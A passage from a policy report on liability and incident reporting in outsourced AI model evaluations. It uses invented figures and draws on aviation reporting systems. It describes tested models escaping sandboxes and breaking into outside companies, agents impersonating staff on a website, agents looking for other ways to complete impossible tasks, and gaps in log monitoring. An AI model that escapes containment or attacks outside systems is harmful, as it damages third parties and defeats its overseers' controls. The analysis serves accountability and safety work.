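METR disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. In the companion review, METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A UK parliamentary committee asked for the unredacted assessment in November. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 but accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11.

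Terms that cover only publication leave it unclear who may see the full version in private. After an incident, the victim could be among those with a reason to ask for it. The freight company would need dates, addresses and a list of deleted records much more than an overall judgement about risk.

METR has also made a lab's influence visible. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR staff read the unredacted report and discussed the redactions in the public version. In May, when it expected Anthropic to revise a different report, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one. Each had an appendix on the differences, so readers could see how METR's opinion had changed along with the lab's text.

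METR's terms are probably better than most evaluators can get. It takes no money from AI companies, and METR's *Updates* records that it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. A company that depends on contracts with a few labs is less able to refuse a lab's veto over publication. OpenAI's published contract excerpts, which require written approval before an evaluator publishes its research, may be closer to what such a company signs.

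### What Anthropic asks of its testing partners

On August 31, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Besides blocking internet access and monitoring tests live, Anthropic wants evaluators to attack their own environments before a test begins. The model first examines the configuration for weaknesses, and the evaluator then tells it to try to escape, and to stop and report if it succeeds. People should closely supervise the attempt, which should run without internet access and ideally with a second sandbox around the first. The evaluator should also confirm that the task has a solution, because agents given an impossible task often look for other ways to complete it.

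The table treats these practices as a division of work and adds two duties that would arise after a failure.

| Task | Who has to do it |
|---|---|
| Cut off the internet and keep access keys outside the environment | No party named |
| Verify the isolation before every evaluation | No party named |
| Have the model try to escape beforehand | Evaluator |
| Confirm that the task is solvable | Evaluator |
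| State the targets, permitted actions and network limits in the prompt | No party named |
| Judge whether a test with internet access can be stopped in time | Anthropic and the evaluator |
| Monitor the run and end it if the model leaves the agreed scope | Evaluator |
| Notify the other party, victims or authorities after a failure | Not covered |
| Pay for the damage | Not covered |

Since Anthropic addressed the practices to its partners, a partner would probably assume that the unassigned tasks were its own. That is reasonable for the network, which the evaluator normally runs, but less so for the prompt. Anthropic supplied the prompt for Irregular's tests, so in an arrangement like that one, Anthropic should be responsible for describing the limits correctly. Naming a party to verify the isolation would have been especially useful, because that task would most directly have exposed the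 open connection.

The instruction about alarms leaves a similar gap. If a run goes out of scope, the monitor should alert "a human" and end the exercise, but Anthropic does not specify whether that person works for the evaluator or the lab. If they work for the evaluator, the published practices do not require anyone to tell Anthropic or the owner of the system that the model attacked. Anthropic's private contracts may well cover this.

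The practices can still affect who is at fault. If an evaluator's contract requires it to try to break out of its own environment and it skips that step, it has breached the contract. Any indemnity and cap would then help determine how much it owes. Anthropic has not said whether the commitments are in its contracts or what happens to a partner that ignores them. It resumed outside cyber evaluations with the practices in place and says it follows them in its own tests.

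In a public statement on August 4, OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests, assesses requests for internet access, and sets expectations for monitoring and for stopping a run. The review would also establish "clearer incident-notification and escalation processes". OpenAI had just received notices from both Irregular and AISI, but its statement gave no time limit for notice and did not discuss who would pay. An evaluator that works for both labs has detailed public instructions from Anthropic about preventing an escape, but OpenAI has only promised to work out how to report one.

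### Standards for evaluators

Shared standards could spare each evaluator from negotiating these points alone. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, has a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. Nine countries and the European Union belong to a parallel government effort, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). In July 2026 the network issued a best-practice document for third-party evaluators to support trust in AI systems (NAAIMES, 2026). The document probably came too early to draw on the break-ins, most of which became public after July.

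Other guidance is mainly about producing useful results. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators state the purpose of a test and the kind of use it represents, so that readers can judge how far the results apply. The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, describes outside assessments as a way to confirm a lab's findings, add independent methods and supply missing expertise. Such guidance is less useful to a company whose records a model has deleted than to readers of a misleading score, who are more likely to notice that a test went wrong if they know how the evaluator ran it.

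### Protection for researchers whom nobody hired

Some people test AI models without an invitation from the lab. The argument for welcoming them is that the tests and testers a lab chooses can miss things. Rumman Chowdhury, head of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, objected at a workshop to a system in which companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*.

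Uninvited researchers usually have no contract with the lab beyond its ordinary terms of service, which may forbid the behaviour they want to test. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) proposes two protections. Under a legal safe harbour, a lab would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow accepted rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend their accounts for such work. Universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for researchers, or the lab could offer a fair appeal against suspension. The proposal is mainly a promise not to punish researchers, rather than a promise to pay their losses, although the paper uses the word "indemnifying".

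Labs already made similar promises for ordinary security bugs. In 2023, OpenAI's vulnerability disclosure policy offered a safe harbour to researchers who followed its rules. One rule required them to keep the details confidential until OpenAI authorised their release, which it aimed to do within 90 days. So even a policy designed to encourage reporting can leave the lab largely in control of when findings are published.

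In a later paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and a larger group proposed a standard form for flaw reports, broad disclosure programmes with legal protection, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. The shared system is the most relevant to outsourced testing because a flaw in one company's model may also exist in a competitor's, just as one fault in Irregular's environment affected four labs. A researcher who tells only one company leaves the others exposed. But the proposal concerns flaws in AI systems, so it would have to extend to the evaluators' own equipment to cover a leaking test environment.

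A safe harbour of this kind would help a hired evaluator less. The evaluator already has the lab's permission to attack the model, so it has less reason to fear account suspension or a lawsuit over the testing itself than losing the client, breaching confidentiality or having to pay under an indemnity. It may also have to report its own mistake, whereas an uninvited researcher usually reports somebody else's. An evaluator that left a network open would need the lab to promise not to hold prompt reporting against it, and perhaps not to use the report to claim damages.

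The lab's promise protects neither group from third parties, because a lab can give up only its own claims, not the freight company's. The promise still removes much of the danger for an uninvited researcher who tests a chatbot through an ordinary account, since that work seldom puts an outside company's database at risk. But for an evaluator that runs thousands of hacking tests with safeguards off, claims from outsiders may be the largest risk.

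### The terms that remain unknown

The basic contract terms for the tests that went wrong in 2026 do not appear to be public. Outsiders don't know whether Irregular had promised to indemnify any of the four labs, whether any lab had promised to indemnify Irregular, or how much either side could owe. They also don't know which company had to verify the isolation, which had to read the logs, how quickly each had to report a problem, or whether Irregular needed a lab's consent to warn a victim or another client.

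Most of what is known about the agreement on METR's investigation of the break-ins also comes from Anthropic and METR. Labs have understandable reasons to keep prices and model details private, but they could release their clauses on notice and publication without revealing either, as OpenAI did when it released excerpts on publication.

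## When does a party that finds a failure gain by reporting it?

Without seeing the contracts, outsiders can't tell what any of these companies stood to lose by reporting. But the choice has a simple structure, so invented figures are enough to show which terms would matter most.

Suppose an evaluator reads its logs and finds that a lab's model broke into an outside company through a fault in the test environment. Nobody else knows. If the evaluator cares only about money, it reports the failure when

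L + R < p(D + K + R)

where

- L is what the evaluator owes after reporting,
- R is the business it loses once clients know of the failure,
- p is the chance that somebody discovers the failure if the evaluator stays silent,
- D is its liability if that happens, and
- K is the extra penalty for having concealed the failure.

The left side is the cost of reporting, and the right side is the expected cost of silence. R is on both sides because clients may leave however they learn of the failure. An evaluator that reports loses their business for certain, while a silent one loses it only if someone else discovers the failure.

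### A worked example

The amounts and probabilities in the examples below are invented, and the amounts are in millions of dollars. Let D = 10, K = 5, R = 4 and p = 0.2. Silence then costs 0.2 × (10 + 5 + 4) = 3.8 on average. The cost of reporting depends on the contract.

| Terms for an evaluator that reports | L | Cost of reporting | Cost of silence | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability | 10 | 14 | 3.8 | 0.74 |
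| Liability cap of 1 | 1 | 5 | 3.8 | 0.26 |
| Full waiver | 0 | 4 | 3.8 | 0.21 |

Silence costs less than reporting in every row. The last column gives the chance of discovery at which the two costs are equal, (L + R) / 19. Even an evaluator that would owe nothing keeps quiet, because reporting would lose it 4 for certain, while a one-in-five chance of losing 19 is an expected loss of only 3.8.

Relief from liability may therefore do little unless discovery becomes more likely or the lab protects the evaluator's business. If p rises to 0.3, silence costs the evaluator 5.7, so it reports under the cap or the waiver. If the lab instead promised to keep an evaluator that reports promptly and drop one that hides a failure, reporting under the cap would cost 1 and silence would cost 3.8. Neither change is enough under full liability, where reporting would still cost at least 10.

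The figures in the table hold only if an evaluator forfeits the cap or waiver by concealing the failure. If the cap applies whether or not the evaluator reports, D also falls to 1, and the expected loss from silence is only 0.2 × (1 + 5 + 4) = 2. The break-even chance of discovery then rises from 0.26 to 0.5. An unconditional cap still narrows the gap between reporting and silence compared with full liability, but it loses much of its effect because it also reduces the expected loss from silence.

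### How likely is discovery, and how much business is at stake?

Nobody knows p for a failed AI test, but there is reason to think it is often low. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a paper on misbehaving AI systems, lists several known undercounts, including at OpenAI and Hugging Face, which both had every reason to look hard. OpenAI's monitors covered 20% of samples in the runs behind two of its reported cases. Hugging Face's first automated scan after the July break-in found only a quarter of the secrets that the company later recovered by reproducing the attacker's decoding method.

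An evaluator that stays silent about a failure may still be found out later, because old records can be searched again with better tools. According to the same paper, a dataset from Transluce, a research organisation, moved the earliest known agent activity from May back to March, and possibly to November 2025. So p has to cover every future search as well as this year's.

The victim of a failure can also report it. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 in which agents probed the site and impersonated staff during an outside alignment evaluation involving a company called Trajectory Labs. Epoch AI said the agents had not accessed any private data. It researches trends in AI, so it was probably better than most targets at recognising what had happened.

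A flaw that several clients share is harder to hide. If four labs each have an independent one-in-five chance of finding it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 0.59. If all the amounts in the example grow in proportion to the number of clients, the break-even values stay the same, and the evaluator would report under the cap or the waiver but not under full liability. In the case Constantin described, one lab's search led to notices to the others.

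A legal duty to report could also raise p, but only if it works. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) formally models the extra exposure from a reporting duty as dependent on the penalty multiplied by the reporting channel's effective coverage, which is the chance that a reportable incident reaches the regulator in usable form. A duty with a narrow scope or weak follow-up therefore adds little to a company's precautions, even when the stated penalty is large.

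R is as uncertain as p. The software executive Sandeep Bhimireddy described Irregular as one of the few organisations able to do advanced security testing for the labs, according to 凤凰网科技's *美AI三巨头翻车牵出这家以色列小公司，它是谁、做错了什么？* (2026), a Chinese summary of CNBC's reporting. This could raise or lower R. An evaluator with a handful of large clients loses a great deal when one leaves, but clients with few alternatives are less likely to leave.

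### The decision to look

An evaluator can also avoid having to choose between reporting a failure and staying silent by not looking for failures. In *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, Arlen (1994) argued that holding a company liable for its employees' crimes can discourage it from monitoring them. Monitoring reduces what the company has to pay by deterring some crimes, but increases it by producing evidence of the crimes that employees still commit.

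*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) illustrates the problem with a company that is liable for every offence the authorities detect. Without monitoring, five employees break the law and the authorities detect each offence with probability 1/5. With monitoring, only three break the law, but the probability of detection rises to 1/2. If the fine is F, the company expects to pay 5 × 1/5 × F = F without monitoring and 3 × 1/2 × F = 1.5F with it, plus the cost of monitoring. A larger fine doesn't help, because it increases both expected fines in the same proportion.

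Their argument is mainly about deliberate wrongdoing and needs some adjustment to apply to failed tests. An employee may behave better because the boss reads the logs, but an evaluator shouldn't count on an AI model to do the same. The evaluator benefits from reading the logs mostly because it can fix a fault before the next run.

In the running example, K applies only to an evaluator that knew about the failure. An evaluator that never read its logs has an expected cost of 0.2 × (10 + 4) = 2.8, which is 1 less than the 3.8 for one that read them and kept quiet. This difference remains even if reading the logs costs nothing. Raising K therefore gives an evaluator that knows about a failure more reason to report it, but also gives other evaluators more reason not to find out.

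An evaluator can still gain by reading the logs if finding the first break-in would prevent a second of the same size through the same fault. In that case, it expects to lose 5.6 if it doesn't look and 3.8 plus the cost of the review if it does, so looking is worthwhile if the review costs less than 1.8. The incentive is therefore stronger in an environment that the evaluator reuses for months than in one it builds for a single test.

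Insurers have faced a similar problem. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems, warns that insurers and their customers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers for limiting liability. Companies then bury their investigators' findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence, so others can't learn from them.

Arlen and Kraakman propose making liability depend partly on whether the company monitored as it should have. A company that did so pays less or nothing, so the evidence it uncovers no longer counts against it in the same way. But a court has to decide how much monitoring was enough, and it may get this wrong.

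A lab and an evaluator could avoid some of that difficulty by writing the duty into the contract, for example by requiring somebody to read the network logs within a day. The lab could then check compliance without waiting for a failure. In the example, an extra penalty of 5 for unread logs, payable if a failure came to light, would equal K and cancel the advantage of ignorance. The penalty could be much smaller if the lab could impose it after a routine check. The contract would still have to specify what the reader should look for, since otherwise an employee could open the file each morning and learn nothing.

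### Lower penalties for those who come forward

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) gives the standard result on self-reporting. In its model, people who report their own harmful acts face a penalty r, and those who don't report face a penalty s if the authorities catch them, which happens with probability p. Someone who is indifferent to risk reports if r ≤ ps. If the penalty for being caught is 15 and the chance of being caught is 0.2, the penalty for reporting can be at most 3.

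The authorities can offer this discount without weakening deterrence, because a person deciding whether to commit the act expects to pay 3 on average with or without the discount. The authorities save money because they needn't investigate people who have confessed. People who dislike risk prefer paying 3 for certain to a one-in-five chance of paying 15.

Kaplow and Shavell's model has no counterpart to R, and this makes a large difference for an evaluator. In the running example, L can't exceed 3.8 − 4 = −0.2, so the lab would have to pay the evaluator $200,000 for reporting to cost it no more than silence. But Arlen and Kraakman warned that a company rewarded for reporting its own agents' misconduct might encourage the misconduct in order to report it. Protecting the evaluator's business instead would avoid that risk, as long as the evaluator ends up no better off than if the test had gone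 well.

Kaplow and Shavell gave three reasons why people don't report violations even when reporting would reduce the penalty. The discount may be too small. People may underestimate the penalty or the chance of being caught, or not realise that they have broken a rule. And some know from their circumstances that the authorities are unlikely to catch them. The last reason is a particular problem for a contract, because an evaluator usually knows better than the lab how likely discovery is. If the lab keeps no transcripts, the evaluator has the only full record and may need a bigger discount than the lab would think to offer.

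Kaplow and Shavell also argued that the discount should be large when the authorities have little evidence and small once they have a lot. A contract could do this by offering full relief for a failure reported within a day or two, and less once the lab has started asking about a strange transcript. Otherwise an evaluator could wait until discovery looked certain and then claim the discount. Kaplow and Shavell thought their reasoning extended to private contracts, and gave the example of an employer that treats workers who admit to drug use or theft more leniently than workers it catches.

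Some evidence suggests that small discounts for reporting don't work. Arlen (2012), in *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, examined the US rules that reduce fines for companies that report their own crimes. A company with a 20% chance of being caught gains by reporting only if the fine after reporting is less than a fifth of the full fine, and Arlen showed that the rules often reduced fines by too little. Crimes by publicly held companies lasted as long after the rules took effect as before, as one would expect if the rules had little effect on detection and reporting. This evidence is weak, since many other things affect how long a crime lasts. From 1999, guidance for federal prosecutors encouraged them not to prosecute companies that policed themselves well, which is a far larger reward than a reduced fine.

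### The lab's choice and the direction of an indemnity

The same inequality applies to a lab that finds a failure, but with different values. Its R might consist of lost customers, unwelcome attention from regulators and a delayed release. R could even be negative if the lab gains more from being open than it loses. According to 凤凰网科技's summary, Trevor Koverko, co-founder of the data company Sapien, suggested that labs have an incentive to disclose some test results so that they can take the initiative with legislators and regulators. Anthropic's quick disclosure in July would fit that motive. It would also fit a belief that the company ought to tell people, which the inequality does not account for.

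An indemnity changes L for both parties. Suppose the freight company's claim is for 10, the lab's R is 2 because it can blame the evaluator, and every other value is as before. Suppose also that one party has promised to indemnify the other in full unless the other conceals the failure.

| Cost to each party | Evaluator indemnifies lab | Lab indemnifies evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Lab reports | 2 | 12 |
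| Lab stays silent | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Evaluator reports | 14 | 4 |
| Evaluator stays silent | 3.8 | 3.8 |

When the evaluator pays, the lab gains by reporting a failure and the evaluator has a strong motive to stay silent. Reversing the indemnity gives the lab the strong motive to stay silent and leaves the evaluator almost indifferent between silence and reporting. A slightly smaller R or a slightly larger K would then lead the evaluator to report.

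Protecting whichever party is more likely to find a failure would therefore help incidents surface. To prevent failures, however, the party that controls the environment should bear the loss. An indemnity from the evaluator serves both aims if the evaluator runs the network and the lab keeps and searches the transcripts, because it protects the lab, which is the likely finder. The aims conflict if the evaluator runs the network and also has the only records, because the party that should bear the loss is then also the likely finder.

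An indemnity is also worth no more than the party giving it can pay. If the evaluator could pay only 3 of the 10, the lab would bear the other 7. Reporting would then cost the lab 9 instead of 2, and staying silent would again cost it less. Labs that want both themselves and their evaluators to report failures therefore have some reason to care whether a small evaluator could pay the indemnity.

Even a lab with good indemnity cover could rationally give its evaluator prompt private notice of a failure and say nothing to the public. It has to tell the evaluator in order to claim on the indemnity, but most of its R comes from publication. Similarly, an evaluator might prefer to warn a victim quietly before telling the client whose business it could lose.

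### When both parties are at fault

After a break-in like Anthropic's, which involved an open network and a wrong prompt, each company can point to the other's mistake, but neither can report the failure without also exposing its own.

Suppose the two parties split the freight company's 10 equally, and each faces its own concealment penalty of 5. Reporting costs the evaluator 5 + 4 = 9, and silence costs it 0.2 × 14 = 2.8. For the lab, the figures are 7 and 2.4. Sharing the liability halves what each would owe, but both still prefer silence.

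The lab would now also pay to keep the evaluator quiet. A report by the evaluator would cost the lab 7, so the lab would gain up to 4.6 from the evaluator's silence. A renewed contract and a shared understanding that the matter was minor could be enough, without a bribe. Arlen and Kraakman saw the same weakness in hiring outsiders as monitors. Even if the contract rewards the monitor for reporting wrongdoing, the company can secretly arrange for it to monitor badly or cover up what it finds, although a monitor with a reputation to protect may refuse.

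Each party's silence depends on trusting the other to stay silent too. If the evaluator thinks there is an even chance that the lab will report, its chance of exposure rises from 0.2 to 0.6, and silence costs 8.4. Reporting still costs 9, but a small reduction in what the evaluator owes when it reports would make reporting cheaper than silence. Competition authorities use this effect against cartels by offering leniency to the first member that confesses. A contract could similarly reserve relief for whichever party reports first.

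Two companies racing to report would have little reason to share their logs and an incentive to blame each other. Anthropic still got part of the cause wrong even though it worked with Irregular on their review. If the two had raced to report instead, they would probably have produced two worse accounts.

Anthropic told Irregular within days and the public within a week, although by the figures above silence would have been the better financial choice. It may have expected somebody else to find the break-ins, since OpenAI's disclosure had just shown what to look for. It may also have had little to pay, or have valued candour highly. The inequality describes financial pressure, which companies sometimes resist.

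### Does forgiving failures cause more of them?

The main objection to waivers is **moral hazard**, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. An evaluator that isn't liable for damage caused through an open network path has less reason to spend money looking for one. It may also take on riskier tests, or more of them, because its prices don't have to cover the damage. Much of the extra harm falls on outside companies that never agreed to the waiver. They could be worse off even if they heard about every failure, because prompt disclosure doesn't undo damage such as a deleted database.

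Another invented example illustrates the objection with numbers. Suppose proper isolation checks cost the evaluator 0.5 a year and reduce the yearly chance of a failure from 20% to 5%. The checks are worth paying for if a failure costs the evaluator more than 0.5 ÷ 0.15, or about 3.3. Assume the evaluator finds every failure and then either reports it or stays silent, whichever costs less.

| Terms for an evaluator that reports | Cost of a failure to the evaluator | Pays for checks? | Failures per 100 years | Failures it reports |
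|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability, business lost | 3.8 | Yes | 5 | 0 |
| Full waiver, business lost | 3.8 | Yes | 5 | 0 |
| Full waiver, business protected | 0 | No | 20 | 20 |
| Owes 3.5, business protected | 3.5 | Yes | 5 | 5 |

The waiver alone does no harm here, but only because the evaluator never uses it. Adding protection for the evaluator's business gets every failure reported, but it also makes failures four times as common. A lab that judged the policy by the number of reports would mistake it for a success.

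The lab could make relief conditional on reporting, so that an evaluator that hides a failure still faces the full 19. But the third row already includes that condition, and the evaluator still skips its checks. Following Kaplow and Shavell, the lab should also limit the relief to just enough that the evaluator loses less by reporting than by staying silent, as in the last row.

The workable range is narrow, because the evaluator will pay for the checks only if it owes more than about 3.3 and will report a failure only if it owes less than 3.8. If the true chance of discovery is 0.1, silence costs the evaluator 1.9, and no amount satisfies both conditions. The lab would then have to choose between having the checks done and having failures reported, unless it could make discovery more likely or concealment more expensive.

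Another reply is to leave the evaluator with a share of the loss. Arlen and Kraakman favoured a scheme of this kind, in which a company pays a substantial penalty even if it has met all its duties to monitor and report, and a larger one if it has neglected them. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* supports the first of these penalties. In its model, liability for actual harm makes a company take more precautions, and this direct effect doesn't depend on how much evidence the company lets others see.

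But a retained share is part of L, so it also discourages reporting. The lab can make up for this by raising K. If K were 50, silence would cost 12.8, and the evaluator would report even if it owed 8 and lost its business. However, a small evaluator might not be able to pay that much. The penalty for ignorance would also have to rise along with the penalty for concealment, or the evaluator could avoid most of the threat by leaving its logs unread.

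The remaining reply is to exclude recklessness from the waiver. An evaluator that knew about an open path and ran the test anyway would then still owe the full 10. This deals with the worst conduct but makes the relief less certain. An evaluator with a full waiver and no business at risk would report only if it put the chance of being judged reckless below 38%, because above that it would expect to owe more than 3.8. Arlen saw a similar problem in the US sentencing rules, under which companies can't be sure of their discount because judges have discretion over the fine. An exception of this kind is likely to keep the worst-looking failures hidden.

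The replies also interfere with each other. If the evaluator owes 3.5 after an honest mistake, it stays silent when it sees more than about a 5% chance of being judged reckless. Raising the chance of discovery from 0.2 to 0.4 would raise that threshold to about 63% without reducing what the evaluator owes.

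## What did aviation learn about protecting people who report errors?

Pilots and air traffic controllers often face the evaluator's choice on a smaller scale. They know of a mistake that nobody else has noticed, and reporting it could get them fined or cause them to lose their licence. Since the 1970s several countries have tried to make reporting the safer option, and some have published counts from before and after they changed the rules.

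The American reporting system grew out of a crash. On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction on the approach to Dulles airport near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. The United pilots reported the mistake through their company's new internal programme, and United warned its own pilots, according to NASA's *ASRS*, an account of the national system that followed. There was no channel for passing the warning to TWA. An evaluator that repairs a leak and tells only its own clients leaves other evaluators in much the same position as TWA.

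### How the US system works

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates American aviation and can fine pilots or suspend their licences. It created a reporting programme in 1975 but recognised that people would be reluctant to report their own errors to an agency that could punish them, so it asked the space agency NASA to receive the reports. NASA had no power to punish anyone and wanted the data for its research on human error. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976 with FAA funding. To avoid conflicts of interest, NASA does not let the system's analysts work for the FAA or an airline.

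The current rules are in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). A report goes through these steps:

1. Someone who made or saw an error sends NASA an account of it, with their name and contact details on a separate strip of the form.
2. NASA screens the report. It forwards reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the accident investigators and the FAA, with the names still attached.
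3. For any other report, an analyst can use the strip to contact the reporter with questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the date and returns it without keeping a copy.
4. NASA deletes anything else that could identify the reporter or the people named in the report. It also removes the names of companies, according to a presentation by NASA (2021).
5. NASA alerts the FAA and others to urgent hazards, and makes reports available for research and training.

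The FAA can't use these reports to punish anyone, except where they concern crimes or accidents. If it learns of the same error from another source, such as a controller, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule. But it imposes no fine or suspension if the pilot proves, with the returned strip, that he or she reported the error to NASA within 10 days. The violation must also have been inadvertent and not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and the pilot must have had no violation on record in the previous five years.

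In the earlier inequality, immunity removes most of L, what the reporter owes, and anonymity removes most of R, the damage to the reporter's reputation and career. A pilot who reports then loses little more than the time it takes to fill in a form, so even a small chance of discovery makes reporting worthwhile.

A pilot can qualify for the waiver even if the FAA already knows about the violation. Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning would favour a smaller reduction in the penalty in that case, but the 10-day deadline has some of the same effect, since a pilot often has to file before knowing whether anyone noticed. The deadline runs from when the pilot became aware of the violation or should have. A pilot therefore can't gain time by not looking, but an evaluator could if the contract's notice period started only when somebody read the log.

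The system has received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 safety alerts, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). It generally gets more than 10,000 reports a month, though in February 2026 it got 8,846, including 4,695 from airline and air taxi pilots and 260 from mechanics. NASA says the reports contributed to several safety rules but accepts that nobody can know how many accidents they prevented. The evidence that people use the system is therefore much stronger than the evidence of how much safer it has made flying.

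### Error, negligence and recklessness

The American conditions reflect an idea that safety specialists later called **just culture**, under which an organisation protects honest error from punishment but not recklessness or concealment. In his foreword to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), the psychologist James Reason wrote that the "no-blame" cultures of the 1990s were better than punishing everyone, but failed to deal with people who wilfully took dangerous risks and offered no way to tell them from everyone else. He reported that aviation organisations that had tried to separate culpable acts from honest errors judged only about 10% of the actions behind bad events to be culpable. If staff believe that figure, they can report most mistakes without fear.

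The same guide sets out four kinds of behaviour distinguished by David Marx, a specialist in workplace safety. In an evaluator's office they might look like this:

| Behaviour | What it means | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | Doing something other than what one should have done, without meaning to | An engineer mistypes a firewall rule |
| Negligence | Failing to see a risk that a reasonable person in the job would have seen | An engineer never considers whether an invented company name is in use |
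| Recklessness | Seeing a serious risk and taking it without justification | An engineer knows that the network is open and runs the test to meet a deadline |
| Intentional violation | Foreseeing the result and going ahead anyway | An engineer lets a model attack a real company to see if it can |

The guide bases a just culture on a policy of disciplining people only for recklessness or worse. Courts generally make people pay for damage caused by negligence, which is a lower threshold. An evaluator could therefore be right not to discipline its engineer for a negligent act and still owe the victim money for it.

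The guide also warns against judging people by how much harm they caused. The break-ins through Irregular's open connection did very different amounts of damage, but if the same oversight by one engineer led to them all, that engineer was equally culpable for each.

Reason's **substitution test** helps with borderline cases. If someone equally motivated, competent and qualified could well have made the same error in the same situation, blaming the individual is probably wrong. If not, the next step is to check whether poor training or selection explains the difference before calling the individual negligent. A related foresight test is whether the person knowingly did something that an average operator would recognise as making a dangerous error more likely, such as using equipment known to be substandard.

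These tests work best in an established profession. Thousands of airline pilots have comparable training, so a panel can say with some confidence what another pilot would have done. Few people build cyber ranges for unreleased AI models, and good practice can change within months, as the AI Security Institute found with open internet access. After an incident had made the risk obvious, a panel would have to decide what a competent tester should have known beforehand.

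The guide suggests that a team drawn from safety, operations, management and human resources decide whether conduct was acceptable. All of them normally work for the employer. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and one of the idea's best-known critics, objects that people draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct after the event rather than discover it, so it matters a great deal who has the power to draw it. An employer's decision also doesn't bind a prosecutor. *Procedural justice for all*, an article on European civil aviation that draws on Dekker's work, warns that using information people reported for safety purposes to hold them legally accountable can damage trust and legitimacy.

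Dekker's objection is at least as serious for a contract between companies. If an evaluator loses its protection for reckless conduct, the lab has a financial reason to call the conduct reckless and the evaluator has one to call it a slip, so neither is a good judge. In the earlier example, even a small chance of an unfavourable ruling was enough to keep the evaluator silent.

### What happened when Denmark protected reporters

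Danish air traffic controllers once risked a fine or suspension for letting two aircraft get too close, known as a loss of separation. Peter Nørbjerg, head of incident investigation at the Danish air traffic company Naviair, told the story in a paper in *Second Workshop on the Investigation and Reporting of Incidents and Accidents* (Hayhurst and Holloway, 2003). In 2000 the chair of the controllers' association said on national television that controllers weren't reporting these events because they feared punishment and exposure. Parliament unanimously passed a new law in May 2001, and the reporting system started on August 15.

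The Danish law made reporting compulsory and set a fine for failing to report. In return, it gave immunity from prosecution and discipline to anyone who reported within 72 hours, except in cases of accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. It also exempted the reports from freedom-of-information requests and made it an offence to breach their confidentiality. Naviair can still retrain a controller or take one off duty after a report, but only to restore competence or safety, never as punishment, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024).

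Pilots and controllers often witness the same event. Under the Danish rules, a pilot's report doesn't incriminate the controller as long as the controller also reports the event, and vice versa. A controller who thinks the pilot will report therefore has a strong reason to report too, but gains nothing by reporting first. A similar rule would put pressure on both a lab and an evaluator to report, without the race that could result if only the first to report got relief.

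Naviair received 20 reports in the first 24 hours and 980 in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. The Global Aviation Information Network cited the increase as a benefit of just culture, but Nørbjerg cautioned that the totals aren't directly comparable, because controllers now had to report many kinds of event they hadn't had to report before. He preferred to compare losses of separation, which had always been reportable. Those reports roughly tripled, from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50, while total reports rose about 65-fold.

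The threefold increase in reports doesn't show how much immunity contributed, because the law introduced immunity, confidentiality and a fine for failing to report all at once, and Naviair ran a large briefing campaign to explain them. Soon afterward, a Scandinavian airliner collided with a small jet on a runway in Milan, which drew attention to safety across the region. Nørbjerg's comparison also has no control group and no independent count of how often aircraft actually got too close. The package as a whole probably did increase reporting, since actual losses of separation are unlikely to have tripled just then.

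Other Danish reports also increased. Flight-safety reports, the category that replaced pilots' earlier reports, rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). The regulator received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002, about 24% of them from air traffic control. The increase lasted, with an average of about 3,700 reports a year up to March 2007, according to Christensen's presentation *Learning from Incidents* (2007).

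Reporting has also fallen when protection weakened. In 1997 the Danish regulator had to disclose the contents of reports under the freedom-of-information law, and Christensen recorded half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996. In the Netherlands, prosecutors charged three controllers after a Delta jet had to abandon its take-off in 1998 because another aircraft was being towed across the runway. The court found the controllers partly to blame but did not punish them. Moxon wrote in *Flight International* that reports from Dutch controllers then fell by 50%. That figure came from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, which was arguing for legal protection at the time. The evidence from both countries is weak because each case rests on a single before-and-after comparison.

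The drop in Danish reports still complicates the case for making AI incidents public, because it followed disclosure of the reports and not a new penalty. Publishing every report in full could discourage people from reporting. Denmark responded by keeping the reports secret and releasing anonymised summaries. Summaries can inform the public about a pattern of risk, but they wouldn't alert a company whose database a model had accessed.

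### The European rule

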